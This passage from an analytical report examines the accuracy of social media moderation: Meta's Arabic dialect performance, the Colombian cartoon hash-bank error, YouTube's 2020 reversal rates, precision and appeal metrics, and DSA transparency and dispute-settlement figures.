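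Identifying a dialect is also easier than understanding it, which will matter more as Meta gives more reviews to language models. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 language models that their developers had released for download. The models did substantially worse in Arabic dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic or English. A model's ability to identify a dialect was only moderately related to how well it could reason in it, and telling a model which dialect it was reading did not consistently help. These models are now more than a year old, and the test measured general ability instead of moderation, so Meta would need to test its current systems on the judgments that reviewers make.

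### Accuracy by language and dialect

In the "shaheed" opinion, the Board asked Meta to publish how well its classifiers perform under the policy on dangerous organisations, in a form comparable across languages or regions. Meta replied in 2024 that it did not intend to collect and share this data "due to a number of limitations", but said it had begun to measure accuracy separately for different kinds of violation within the policy.

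Meta's final report on BSR's recommendations, from December 2025, contains no accuracy figures for any language or dialect. In 2026 the Board was still waiting for data from Meta's newer system for measuring reviewers' accuracy. Meta's overall precision figures, about 91 and 92 percent, are little help in judging accuracy for a single dialect. If one removal in 100 involved a Palestinian Arabic post, a drop in precision on those posts from 91 to 50 percent would lower the overall figure by only 0.4 percentage points.

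Meta appears to have some of the missing figures for Arabic. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reported for the Guardian that the company had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A copy of the article in News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* describes internal documents in which Arabic has a "policy precision" measure but Hebrew does not. Meta replied that it checked accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

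In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), outside researchers had Arab annotators judge 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had moderated, most of them about the conflict of May 2021. The annotators found that the pro-Palestinian posts did not break Facebook's rules, but agreed that the posts containing hate speech did, so they were evidently not approving every post. Their disagreement with Facebook doesn't show whether a classifier or a reviewer made the original mistake. Some of the removals may also have been correct under Facebook's detailed instructions, as removing the road complaint would have been.

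*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested how well models detect sexism in several Arabic dialects. Models with similar overall scores could make opposite mistakes. OpenAI's general language model GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussions of modesty and neutral debates about gender roles, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism in the form of flattery or advice on how women should behave. A single accuracy score for each dialect would not show which of these mistakes a model makes, so Meta would also have to report wrong flags and missed violations separately.

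In the same paper, the models did better with English prompts than with Arabic ones in 34 of 40 settings, even though the posts were in Arabic. This is little evidence of whether human reviewers would benefit from instructions in Arabic, but Meta shouldn't assume that translating its instructions would also help its language models.

*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) is a benchmark for software that classifies harmful Arabic content, and it takes dialect into account. Meta could run its classifiers on a benchmark like this and publish the scores without exposing any user's posts. It would still need to test its human reviewers separately.

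### Harmful posts that stayed up

Besides wrongful removals, the consultancy BSR found that Meta had left up Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas. The evidence pointed to a larger problem with missed violations in Hebrew, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis. Meta also mistakenly removed some Israeli users' posts or restricted their accounts.

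Groups campaigning for changes in enforcement continued to report both problems. *Israel and Palestine*, published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 two years after BSR's review, argued that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". *Shaheed*, published by CyberWell, which opposed loosening the rule, argued that prohibited posts using the word were already staying online. Neither claim shows how often enforcement was wrong.

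Both complaints about Arabic can be true, because a reviewer who doesn't know a dialect can mistake a lament for praise of terrorism and also miss a threat phrased in local slang. Changing the removal threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Reviewers who know the dialect could reduce both, so dialect routing is worth paying for even if Meta cares only about safety.

Missed violations are harder to count, because someone has to search for harmful posts among all those that stay up. BSR asked Meta to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or Arabs. The Oversight Board later called for a method of doing this in its decision on the slogan "From the River to the Sea". In December 2025, Meta said it would take no further action on the idea, citing limited resources and other priorities.

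## Cases in which reviewers did overrule the machine

This report has so far described mostly reviewers who got their decisions wrong, partly because the Oversight Board hears only from users whose appeals failed. Successful appeals are rarely visible, but in a case about a cartoon from Colombia, reviewers restored copies 210 times before the Board took up one of the failed appeals. YouTube's figures for 2020, when the company sent many of its reviewers home, show more broadly what human review had been catching.

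### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the National Police crest but showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground, with a motto Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta's software removed the comment 16 months later because the cartoon matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. The comment had three views, and nobody had reported it.

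A human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, and the software had then removed identical images elsewhere on the platform. 
Of the users who lost a copy, 215 appealed, and reviewers decided in 210 of those appeals (98 percent) that the cartoon broke no rule.

These reversals are strong evidence that reviewers do not always defer to software, since a reviewer who trusted the match would have upheld the removal. Meta's banks can also include guidance for people reviewing banked content. The Board did not report whether these reviewers saw any, but if they did, they rejected it almost every time. Meta said in the later abortion cases that it generally requires two reviews to overturn a decision. If that rule applied here and the reviewers judged independently, each must have been right about 99 percent of the time.

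Still, all 215 appeals concerned the same drawing, and a few people may have handled many of them. The 98 percent success rate shows that reviewers could judge this cartoon reliably, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they judge other posts.

The user whose case reached the Board was one of the few who lost. On appeal, Meta dropped the finding about criminal organisations but kept the comment down under its rule on violence and incitement. Whoever made that decision evidently disagreed with the software's reason for the removal, so they were not simply deferring to it. They may have mistaken a drawing of violence for a call to commit it, or looked for another rule to justify a removal that had already happened. If this user had won too, outsiders would probably never have heard about the other 210.

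### How a bank copies a mistake

The Board's account makes it possible to follow the error from one decision to the next:

1. An at-scale reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule and belongs in a bank. For banks under the policy on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before the image goes in.
2. Software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank for that part of the policy.
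3. The software looks for the same image elsewhere. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts, which is how a comment from 2020 could disappear in 2022.
4. When the software finds a match, it takes the action set for that bank, such as deleting the post or adding a warning screen.
5. If a user appeals and wins, Meta restores that user's post. The hash stays in the bank, so the software goes on removing other copies.

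The software correctly recognised the cartoon each time and applied the original human decision without reassessing it against the rules. That decision caused every wrong removal, so the reviewers who restored the copies were overruling their own colleagues.

Requiring two reviewers to agree makes such mistakes rarer but cannot prevent them. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless images and their errors are independent, both will flag about one harmless image in 2,500. That error rate would be good for decisions on single posts, but one harmless image added to a bank can lead to thousands of removals.

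Appeals then restore only some of the wrongly removed posts. Suppose a wrong entry removes 10,000 copies, 3 percent of the owners appeal and 98 percent of those appeals succeed. Meta would restore 294 posts and leave 9,706 down, even though its reviewers decided nearly every appeal correctly. The public cannot do this calculation for the Colombian cartoon, because Meta barred the Board from disclosing the total number of removals. Meta was concerned that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

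Meta had a system for spotting banked images with many successful appeals. It sent an alert about the cartoon to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, the cartoon was still in the bank, and the Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted anyone responsible for reviewing it. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals, along with the strikes and account restrictions, including for users who had never appealed.

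### Meta's response to the Board

The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked content when users often appeal its removal and often win. Meta agreed to do so in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. Different teams run the banks, and Meta said it would introduce the checks gradually, though some teams already had them.

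Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. People can then review the banked image. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find patterns in the causes of wrong removals. If its staff decide that an image is harmless, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing posts that match it.

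Meta did not say how many successful appeals would trip the circuit breaker. With a threshold of ten, the software would probably have stopped removing copies of the Colombian cartoon after ten or eleven appeals, long before the 215th. The risk of abuse seems small, because people who wanted to restore a harmful image would have to persuade reviewers as well as file appeals.

But the circuit breaker works only if enough users appeal and reviewers recognise the mistake. If a wrong entry removes 100 copies and 3 percent of the owners appeal, three successful appeals may not be enough to trip it. If someone banked an image that quotes a slur to condemn it, and appeal reviewers kept misreading it, the low reversal rate would make the entry look correct.

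Another recommendation concerned speed. Meta said that for some established banks, its teams identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours so that people can review them. It promised to develop standards for every bank but did not expect to set a single time limit, because the banks serve different purposes.

Meta declined to publish the banks' error rates by policy and said it would provide no further updates on the request. It argued that the figures could confuse people, because a later stage of enforcement may correct an error made at an earlier one. The cartoon case weakens this argument, because appeals corrected the error for 210 users but everyone who did not appeal had to wait for the Board. Meta's overall precision figures from 2026 do not show how the banks perform.

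### How wrong labels reach a classifier

Deleting a hash stops all the removals that depend on it, but a mistake in a classifier's training data is harder to undo. Training adjusts the classifier's scores to match past human decisions as closely as possible. One wrong label among thousands usually makes little difference, but a mistake that reviewers keep making, as they might with a phrase from an unfamiliar Arabic dialect, can affect the scores of many new posts.

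Veitch (2021), in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, described this sort of training to US senators on behalf of YouTube. Her example was about "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules. YouTube recommends these less often but does not remove them. Outside evaluators give each video in a sample up to nine ratings, with experts such as doctors rating some videos. YouTube trains models on the consensus and applies them to all its videos.

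Nine ratings protect well against one careless evaluator, but much less against a misunderstanding that most of the evaluators share. In the case of the Swedish post about domestic violence, for example, seven identical labels would have looked like excellent training data.

If a classifier has been trained on incorrect labels, the company has to correct the labels and retrain the model, because there is no single entry to delete. The company also has no simple list of the posts that were removed because of those labels. Successful appeals can supply the corrections if the company uses their results in training.

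### YouTube with fewer reviewers

On YouTube, software normally looks for suspect videos and sends them to people to review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that reviewers clear "millions of videos" flagged by software every quarter. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* reports that YouTube removed nearly 5.3 million software-flagged videos in the last quarter of 2019. Even if "millions" meant only two million, reviewers cleared at least 27 percent of the flagged videos that YouTube either removed or cleared. Some of the cleared videos may have broken the rules, so this figure measures how often reviewers disagreed with the software, not how often they were right. But it suggests that they did not simply agree with the software every time.

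In March 2020 YouTube closed moderation offices because of the pandemic and lost much of its human review. It let software remove many videos without that review, knowing that some would be harmless. It could have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, but that would have left more harmful videos online.

The figures below come from YouTube's enforcement reports. Android Central gives the 2019 figures. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the 2020 figures, and the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* gives the exact number of appeals. The last row shows a later quarter from Google's *Transparency Report*.

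| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October to December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | 161,000 | 50% |
| Later quarter | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% |

The second quarter of 2020 resembles a natural experiment, in which researchers compare results before and after an outside event changes one part of a system. The pandemic took people out of the first review for reasons unrelated to how well they or the software were performing. People still heard appeals, so their decisions give some idea of the mistakes that human reviewers would have prevented at the first stage.

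Creators appealed only a slightly larger share of removals in the second quarter (about 2.9 percent) than in the first (about 2.7 percent), but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The second quarter had about 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements than the first. If the other appeals succeeded at the first-quarter rate, about 75 percent of the additional ones succeeded.

The rise in reversals is also evidence that reviewers watched the videos. If they had always trusted the software, they would have reinstated nothing in either quarter. If they had reversed 25% of removals without looking closely, the rate would have stayed at 25%. Instead, they reversed more removals as the software made more mistakes, as reviewers who watched the videos would.

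Another possible explanation is that reviewers gave creators the benefit of the doubt more often because they knew YouTube expected its software to make more mistakes and had prepared for more appeals. That would still be the opposite of deference, but the additional reinstatements would be weaker evidence that reviewers had judged each video correctly.

According to Google, each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. This avoids the problem Meta had in Sweden and Somaliland, where reviewers heard appeals against their own decisions.

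### What else changed in 2020

The pandemic forced YouTube to do without many reviewers, but removing more videos was the company's choice. Facebook largely did the opposite, according to Tubefilter, and its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79 percent. YouTube's figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and a decision to accept more mistakes.

That decision affected some subjects much more than others. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) reported that about a third of the videos removed in the second quarter were removed for endangering child safety. This category included dares and challenges, some posted innocently. A different mix of removed videos would have changed the reversal rate even if the reviewers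 had stayed.

People were also using YouTube differently. Wojcicki (2021), then the company's chief executive, wrote in *Letter from Susan* that watch time rose 25 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and daily livestreams grew 45 percent in the first half of the year. YouTube also introduced rules against medical misinformation about COVID-19. New creators and new rules could both have led to more mistakes, with or without human review.

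At the same time, YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and having more time for each video could have helped them find mistakes. It also stopped giving strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed. Creators without a strike had less reason to appeal, so those who did may have had stronger cases than usual.

The data have two weaknesses. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements fall in a later quarter than the removal. In June 2020, YouTube also corrected its count of appeals and its reinstatement data for the last quarter of 2019, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so the first row of the table is less reliable than the others.

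The doubling is still meaningful. YouTube attributed the errors to using software with less human review, and in September its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter (2020). By then the company was bringing back more reviewers. But the figures cannot show how much of the rise would have happened if YouTube had lost the reviewers and left its removal thresholds unchanged.

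The later quarter's figures do not settle this either. The 15 percent reversal rate could reflect better decisions at the first review, but creators appealed 5.1 percent of removals in that quarter. If many of the additional appeals were weak, the rate would have fallen even if those decisions had not improved.

### Instagram without appeals

Instagram had no appeals during the same months, according to EFF, an American digital rights organisation that examined Facebook's transparency report. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about one million images as child nudity or sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. If users had appealed and won at the earlier rate, Instagram would have restored about 8,000. Fewer mistakes could explain some of the difference, but the drop is so large that many harmless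 images almost certainly stayed down.

In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, without an appeal from users. That was about 6 percent of such removals, and far more than the 180,100 that users had appealed in the first quarter. The report does not explain how Facebook found these mistakes. Correcting a faulty bank entry or classifier could restore many posts at once, as happened on a smaller scale with the Colombian cartoon.

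### Why these mistakes were easier to correct

A reviewer could tell from the picture itself that the cartoon was innocent, by recognising that it mocked the police and did not promote a criminal gang. Reviewers of the wampum belt post had to weigh hateful words against the rest of the post.

However, reviewers upheld the removal of the news posts from Somaliland in all eight appeal reviews, although the posts were at least as plainly harmless as the cartoon. Fatigue and a faulty review tool may explain those mistakes, but even a very accurate process will make some like them. If users appealed the removal of 100,000 harmless posts and reviewers restored 98 percent, 2,000 would stay down, far more than the Oversight Board could examine.

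The number of appeals mattered instead because it gave Meta 210 decisions pointing to the same error, enough to trigger an alert. The Argentine poem had one author and one appeal, so there was no pattern for a circuit breaker to detect. Counter-speech in an author's own words will gain little from such a check unless it looks for mistakes across different posts, such as all those containing a particular slur.

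YouTube's post gives a single reversal rate for all kinds of video, so it is unclear how well reviewers did when context mattered. Because the software removed videos more broadly, it probably caught many that a person could quickly see were harmless. Appeals over thousands of wrongly removed videos of dares could raise the overall reversal rate without improving a journalist's chance of getting a report about extremists restored.

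## What platforms' appeal and restoration figures show

YouTube's reversal rate covers only the removals that creators appealed. It is easy to confuse with the restoration totals and estimates of their own accuracy that platforms also publish. A platform can truthfully report that it reverses 30 percent of appealed decisions and that 91 percent of its removals are correct, because the first figure covers only appealed decisions and the second covers all removals.

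### Four measures of the same removals

For each of its main policies, Meta publishes the number of posts it acted on, the number that users appealed and the number it later restored. The restored posts include some that Meta put back after finding the mistake without an appeal, so dividing all restorations by appeals would overstate how often appeals succeed.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a quarter, and 90,000 of them broke no rule. Users appeal 40,000 of the removals and win 12,000 of those appeals. The platform restores another 3,000 harmless posts without an appeal.

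| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Appeal rate | 40,000 appealed removals | 1,000,000 removals | 4% |
| Reversal rate | 12,000 successful appeals | 40,000 appeals | 30% |
| Restoration rate | 15,000 restored posts | 1,000,000 removals | 1.5% |
| Precision | 910,000 correct removals | 1,000,000 removals | 91% |

If every restored post was harmless, this platform has corrected 15,000 of its 90,000 mistakes, or one in six. None of the four measures gives that fraction. To calculate it, an outsider would need the number of restored posts and the precision for the same set of removals.

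A reversal rate can also fall without any improvement in moderation. If reviewers in the example became stricter and granted only 6,000 appeals, the rate would drop to 15 percent, although the platform would have removed the same harmless posts. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a falling number of reversals is never an improvement in itself. All three work at Meta, but their paper is theoretical and uses none of the company's data.

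They mainly argue that successful appeals show the minimum number of wrong removals. People who appeal are not a random sample, so their success rate cannot be applied to everyone else, but each genuine reversal is still one mistake. In the example, 12,000 reversals out of a million removals show that precision is no higher than 98.8 percent. The true figure, 91 percent, is much lower because most people whose harmless posts were removed either never appealed or lost their appeals.

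In the paper's example, a platform aims for 97 percent precision, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. The reversals amount to 4.7 percent of removals, while the target allows only 3 percent to be wrong. The platform therefore missed its target unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. This conclusion holds only if the reversals belong to the same million removals and the appeal reviewers applied the same rules to the same evidence as the original decisions.

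This check works poorly when the software, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a post in the same way. If Meta's auditors had read the wampum belt post as the first two reviewers did, the audit would have counted the removal as correct, and the failed appeal would have added nothing to the reversals. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a shared misreading makes precision look better and hides the errors that would lower it.

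### How Meta estimates precision

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples posts it has acted on, and people label each one as violating or not violating. Meta uses the violating share of the sample to estimate the share among all the posts it acted on. It gives the estimate as a range to allow for chance in which posts were sampled. If it repeated the exercise 100 times, it would expect about 95 of the ranges to contain the true figure.

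The width of the range depends on the sample size. If 910 of 1,000 randomly sampled removals were correct, the range would run from about 89 to 93 percent. With a sample of 100,000, it would be about 0.4 percentage points wide. Meta gives no sample size in its explanation, and the headline figures are rounded and have no ranges, so it is hard to tell whether a one-point change is meaningful.

Meta admits that the people who label the samples sometimes make mistakes. It may have two people label the same post and a third settle any disagreement. This should catch careless errors, but not a misunderstanding that all three share.

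Meta also says that the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions and it is still working to include the rest. It samples posts in several languages and is confident that the global estimate is representative.

The labels can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported more nudity, graphic violence and bullying on its platforms, but attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how people labelled its samples. Those samples measured how much violating content users see. If the people who label the precision samples also became more inclined to find violations, measured precision would rise even if Meta removed the same posts.

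By March 2026 Meta was using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta did not say whether AI would also label the precision samples. If AI did label them, Meta would need to ensure that the labelling model did not make the same mistakes as the models that remove posts.

### Meta's record since December 2024

Before it published precision figures, Meta gave rougher estimates. It said that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts every day, one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

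Meta then turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and required more than one layer of review before some removals. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a total reduction there of more than 75 percent.

These reductions are good news for American users, but they don't show how much precision improved, because Meta also acted on less content in many policy areas. If a platform goes from 100 removals with 16 mistakes to 50 removals with 8, it halves its mistakes, but its precision stays at 84 percent. Meta also reported fewer appeals and restorations, which would happen whether its precision improved or it only acted on less content.

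The first global precision figures covered the third quarter of 2025:

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mistakes steady apart from a bug | Mistakes steady apart from a bug |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

Meta summarised the first figures as about one mistake in every ten removals, and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. The second figure is so low because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta left alone. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

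In the fourth quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how many posts the bug affected or how many the company restored. The number restored would have been worth reporting, because Meta could presumably have found the affected posts itself instead of waiting for users to appeal.

Meta's latest figure for Facebook may show hardly any improvement, since the earlier figure of "more than 90 percent" could have meant 91. Instagram seems to have improved more, although some of the rise could reflect changes in labelling. At these rates, eight or nine of every 100 removals are wrong.

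### Restorations beside estimated errors

Dividing Meta's restorations by its estimated errors for the third quarter of 2025 would not give a reliable share of errors corrected. Meta reports restorations separately for each policy, while its precision figure covers most enforcement actions without listing the ones it leaves out, so the restorations would not add up to a total with the same scope. Some of the restored posts would also have been removed in an earlier quarter.

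Comparing TikTok's worldwide and EU figures can mislead, because they cover different periods and types of removal as well as different regions. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8 percent of removals. In its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok put the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6 percent, which implies that 2.4 percent of automated removals were wrong.

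TikTok's reinstatement figure is global and includes videos removed by people, while its error figure covers automated moderation in the EU. If both covered the same removals, TikTok would have reinstated twice as many videos as it had wrongly removed. This discrepancy may arise because TikTok is much less accurate outside the EU, or because its reviewers make more mistakes than its software. TikTok may also have reinstated videos that it removed before October. It is impossible to tell from the published totals which explanation is right.

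TikTok (2026) presents its reinstatement rate of under 5 percent as data on the accuracy of its moderation. If the reinstatements were justified, the rate is a minimum for the share of removals that were mistakes. It does not show that at least 95 percent of removals were correct, because TikTok could have had the same rate by rejecting valid appeals.

### Reports under the Digital Services Act

Many of the more detailed figures exist because the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template to report the accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violating posts that the software catches) of automated removals.

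The first reports to use this template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms, six of which appear in the table below. The first column counts actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, whether software or a person decided. The other columns cover only automated moderation.

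| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Precision | Implied share of wrong removals | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 96% | 4% | 52% | 100% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 97% | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 97.6% | 2.4% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0.15% | 98.9% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 94% | 6% | 95% | 84% |
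| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 96% | 4% | 93% | 92% |

Facebook's accuracy of 100 percent is a rounded figure, so it is compatible with a recall of 52 percent. If 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them along with two harmless posts, it makes 50 mistakes: 48 missed violations and two wrongful removals. Its accuracy is still 99.995 percent, almost entirely because it correctly left 999,898 harmless posts alone.

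TikTok evidently did not calculate its accuracy this way. If its three percentages describe a single set of posts, they can all be correct only if about 96 percent of those posts broke the rules. TikTok's lower accuracy score is therefore not evidence that its software is worse than Facebook's.

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from the same set of posts. At the stated precision and recall, for every 100 violating posts the software correctly removes, it wrongly removes about six harmless ones and misses about five violations. About 90 percent of those decisions are right, and counting harmless posts correctly left up would raise that share, but Snapchat reports 84 percent accuracy. It may have averaged figures from different countries or calculated them from different samples.

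These differences are possible partly because neither the law nor the template defines accuracy. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a platform could have people check a random sample of decisions, or report the share of decisions that users did not successfully contest. The second method takes almost no work, and the reported accuracy rises whenever the platform grants fewer complaints. Platforms must describe their method, but they do not have to set an accuracy target in advance against which readers could judge the results.

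Meta's European figures are also much better than its global ones. Instagram's 97 percent precision implies three wrong removals in 100, while the global figure for the third quarter of 2025 allowed for up to 13. The European figure covers only automated removals, while the global one also includes decisions by reviewers. Reviewers' errors could explain the difference, but the software could also work better in European languages than in others.

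Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official EU languages. Meta can therefore measure automated moderation by language, at least across all policies together, although it had declined to give the Oversight Board a comparison by language for its policy on dangerous organisations. Arabic is not an official EU language, so the law does not require figures for it, even though many people in the EU post in Arabic.

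### How many decisions software made

Platforms must also send the European Commission a record of each moderation action for a public database. These records should match the totals in the platforms' own reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found large gaps. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions on users' content, while the database contained about 170,000. For TikTok, the figures were 259 million and 169 million. The researchers could not tell which source was more accurate.

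The records are also inconsistent about automation. TikTok marked 91 percent of its actions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest's records show that people detected nearly all the content and that decisions were only partly automated, but its report shows very high levels of full automation.

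These contradictions make it hard to tell how many people looked at a post before a platform removed it. A platform might call a decision partly automated because software found the post and a person removed it, or because a person set up a rule that software applied. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define these terms more precisely and to check reports automatically before publication. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, likewise found in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026) that the reports of the eight largest social media platforms give only limited insight.

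TikTok's more recent report covers the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in that period, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta's European staff also shrank, from about 7,700 in March to 5,900, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

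### Complaints that people must help decide

Smaller teams could make it harder to handle complaints properly. Article 20 of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated. For users in the EU, this rules out rejections like the one in the Al-Shifa Hospital video case, where software denied the appeal based on its own scores.

The rule does not specify how closely a person must review a decision. A platform could have a language model recommend an outcome and a reviewer approve it after a glance. It could then argue that staff had supervised the decision, even if the reviewer always deferred to the model. This would not be visible in a count of the complaints that people handled.

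The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had nevertheless reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally since the Act began to apply. Those almost 50 million reversals include some decisions about accounts and about posts that platforms had made less visible. They are strong evidence that appeals are worth having and that platforms do not always approve their first decisions.

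The 30 percent combines platforms, rules and types of decision, so the rate for counter-speech or news could be very different. The figure also does not measure how many of the other 70 percent were correct. Platforms can also differ in what they count, because some appeals end without a decision, for example when the user withdraws. If 100 people appeal, 20 withdraw and 24 win, the reversal rate is 24 percent of all appeals but 30 percent of decided ones. In the comparison by Trujillo and colleagues, only Pinterest reported partial reversals.

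In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were not letting users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). If that finding is correct, Meta's reversal figures in the EU would understate its mistakes even more than appeal figures normally do.

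### Rulings from outside the platforms

The Act also lets users take a dispute, without going to court, to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost. The bodies' decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which judges whether a platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes more than 10,200 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default without judging who was right. The figures for default decisions on particular types of dispute are approximate:

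| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Posts left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59 to 88 percent, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate, not that its original decision was wrong. An earlier report by the centre had the same problem. RTÉ reported that the centre had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, but about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults.

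The 52 percent overturn rate for removed posts is more informative, because the centre saw each post and compared it with the platform's rules. The rate was 55 percent for Facebook, 49 percent for TikTok and 47 percent for Instagram. The centre overturned 22 of 36 removals under the rules on dangerous organisations, which have caused problems for news about Hamas and the Taliban, and 35 of 77 under the rules on hate speech. It did not report how many of these posts were news or counter-speech.

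These rates are far higher than platforms' own estimates of the share of removals that are wrong, mainly because people are more likely to dispute a removal they think they can overturn. Platforms also decided which posts the centre could review. If they withheld posts whose removal they found hard to defend, the true rate among all disputes would be above 52 percent, but the missing cases might be no different from the rest if platforms mostly had trouble finding old content.

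The centre also reviewed posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and decided that 70 percent broke the rules. Campaign groups brought many of these cases, sometimes hundreds at a time, so they are no more representative than the disputed removals. A platform could lower its rate of wrongful removals just by enforcing its rules less, but it would then leave up more posts that break them.

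A Berlin body called User Rights produced similar results in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms' original decisions failed in 84.4 percent of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of the cases that received a substantive legal review. Of the disputes over restricted content in which User Rights expected the platform to provide that content, 66 percent were decided because information was missing, almost always in the user's favour. Several of the paper's authors work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation tools and advice, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful.

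In 35.8 percent of completed cases, the platform changed its decision early, after User Rights had passed on the user's explanation. Meta has also reversed its decisions early on many posts that the Oversight Board selected. The 72.1 percent figure is harder to interpret because platforms had already conceded some of their mistakes before anyone ruled on them.

Users who win a dispute do not always get their post back. User Rights found that platforms ended up handling content as it recommended in 64.9 percent of cases, but the figure was close to 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta. Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to reach a decision, and it still lacks consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions.

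### Posts that a person had already confirmed

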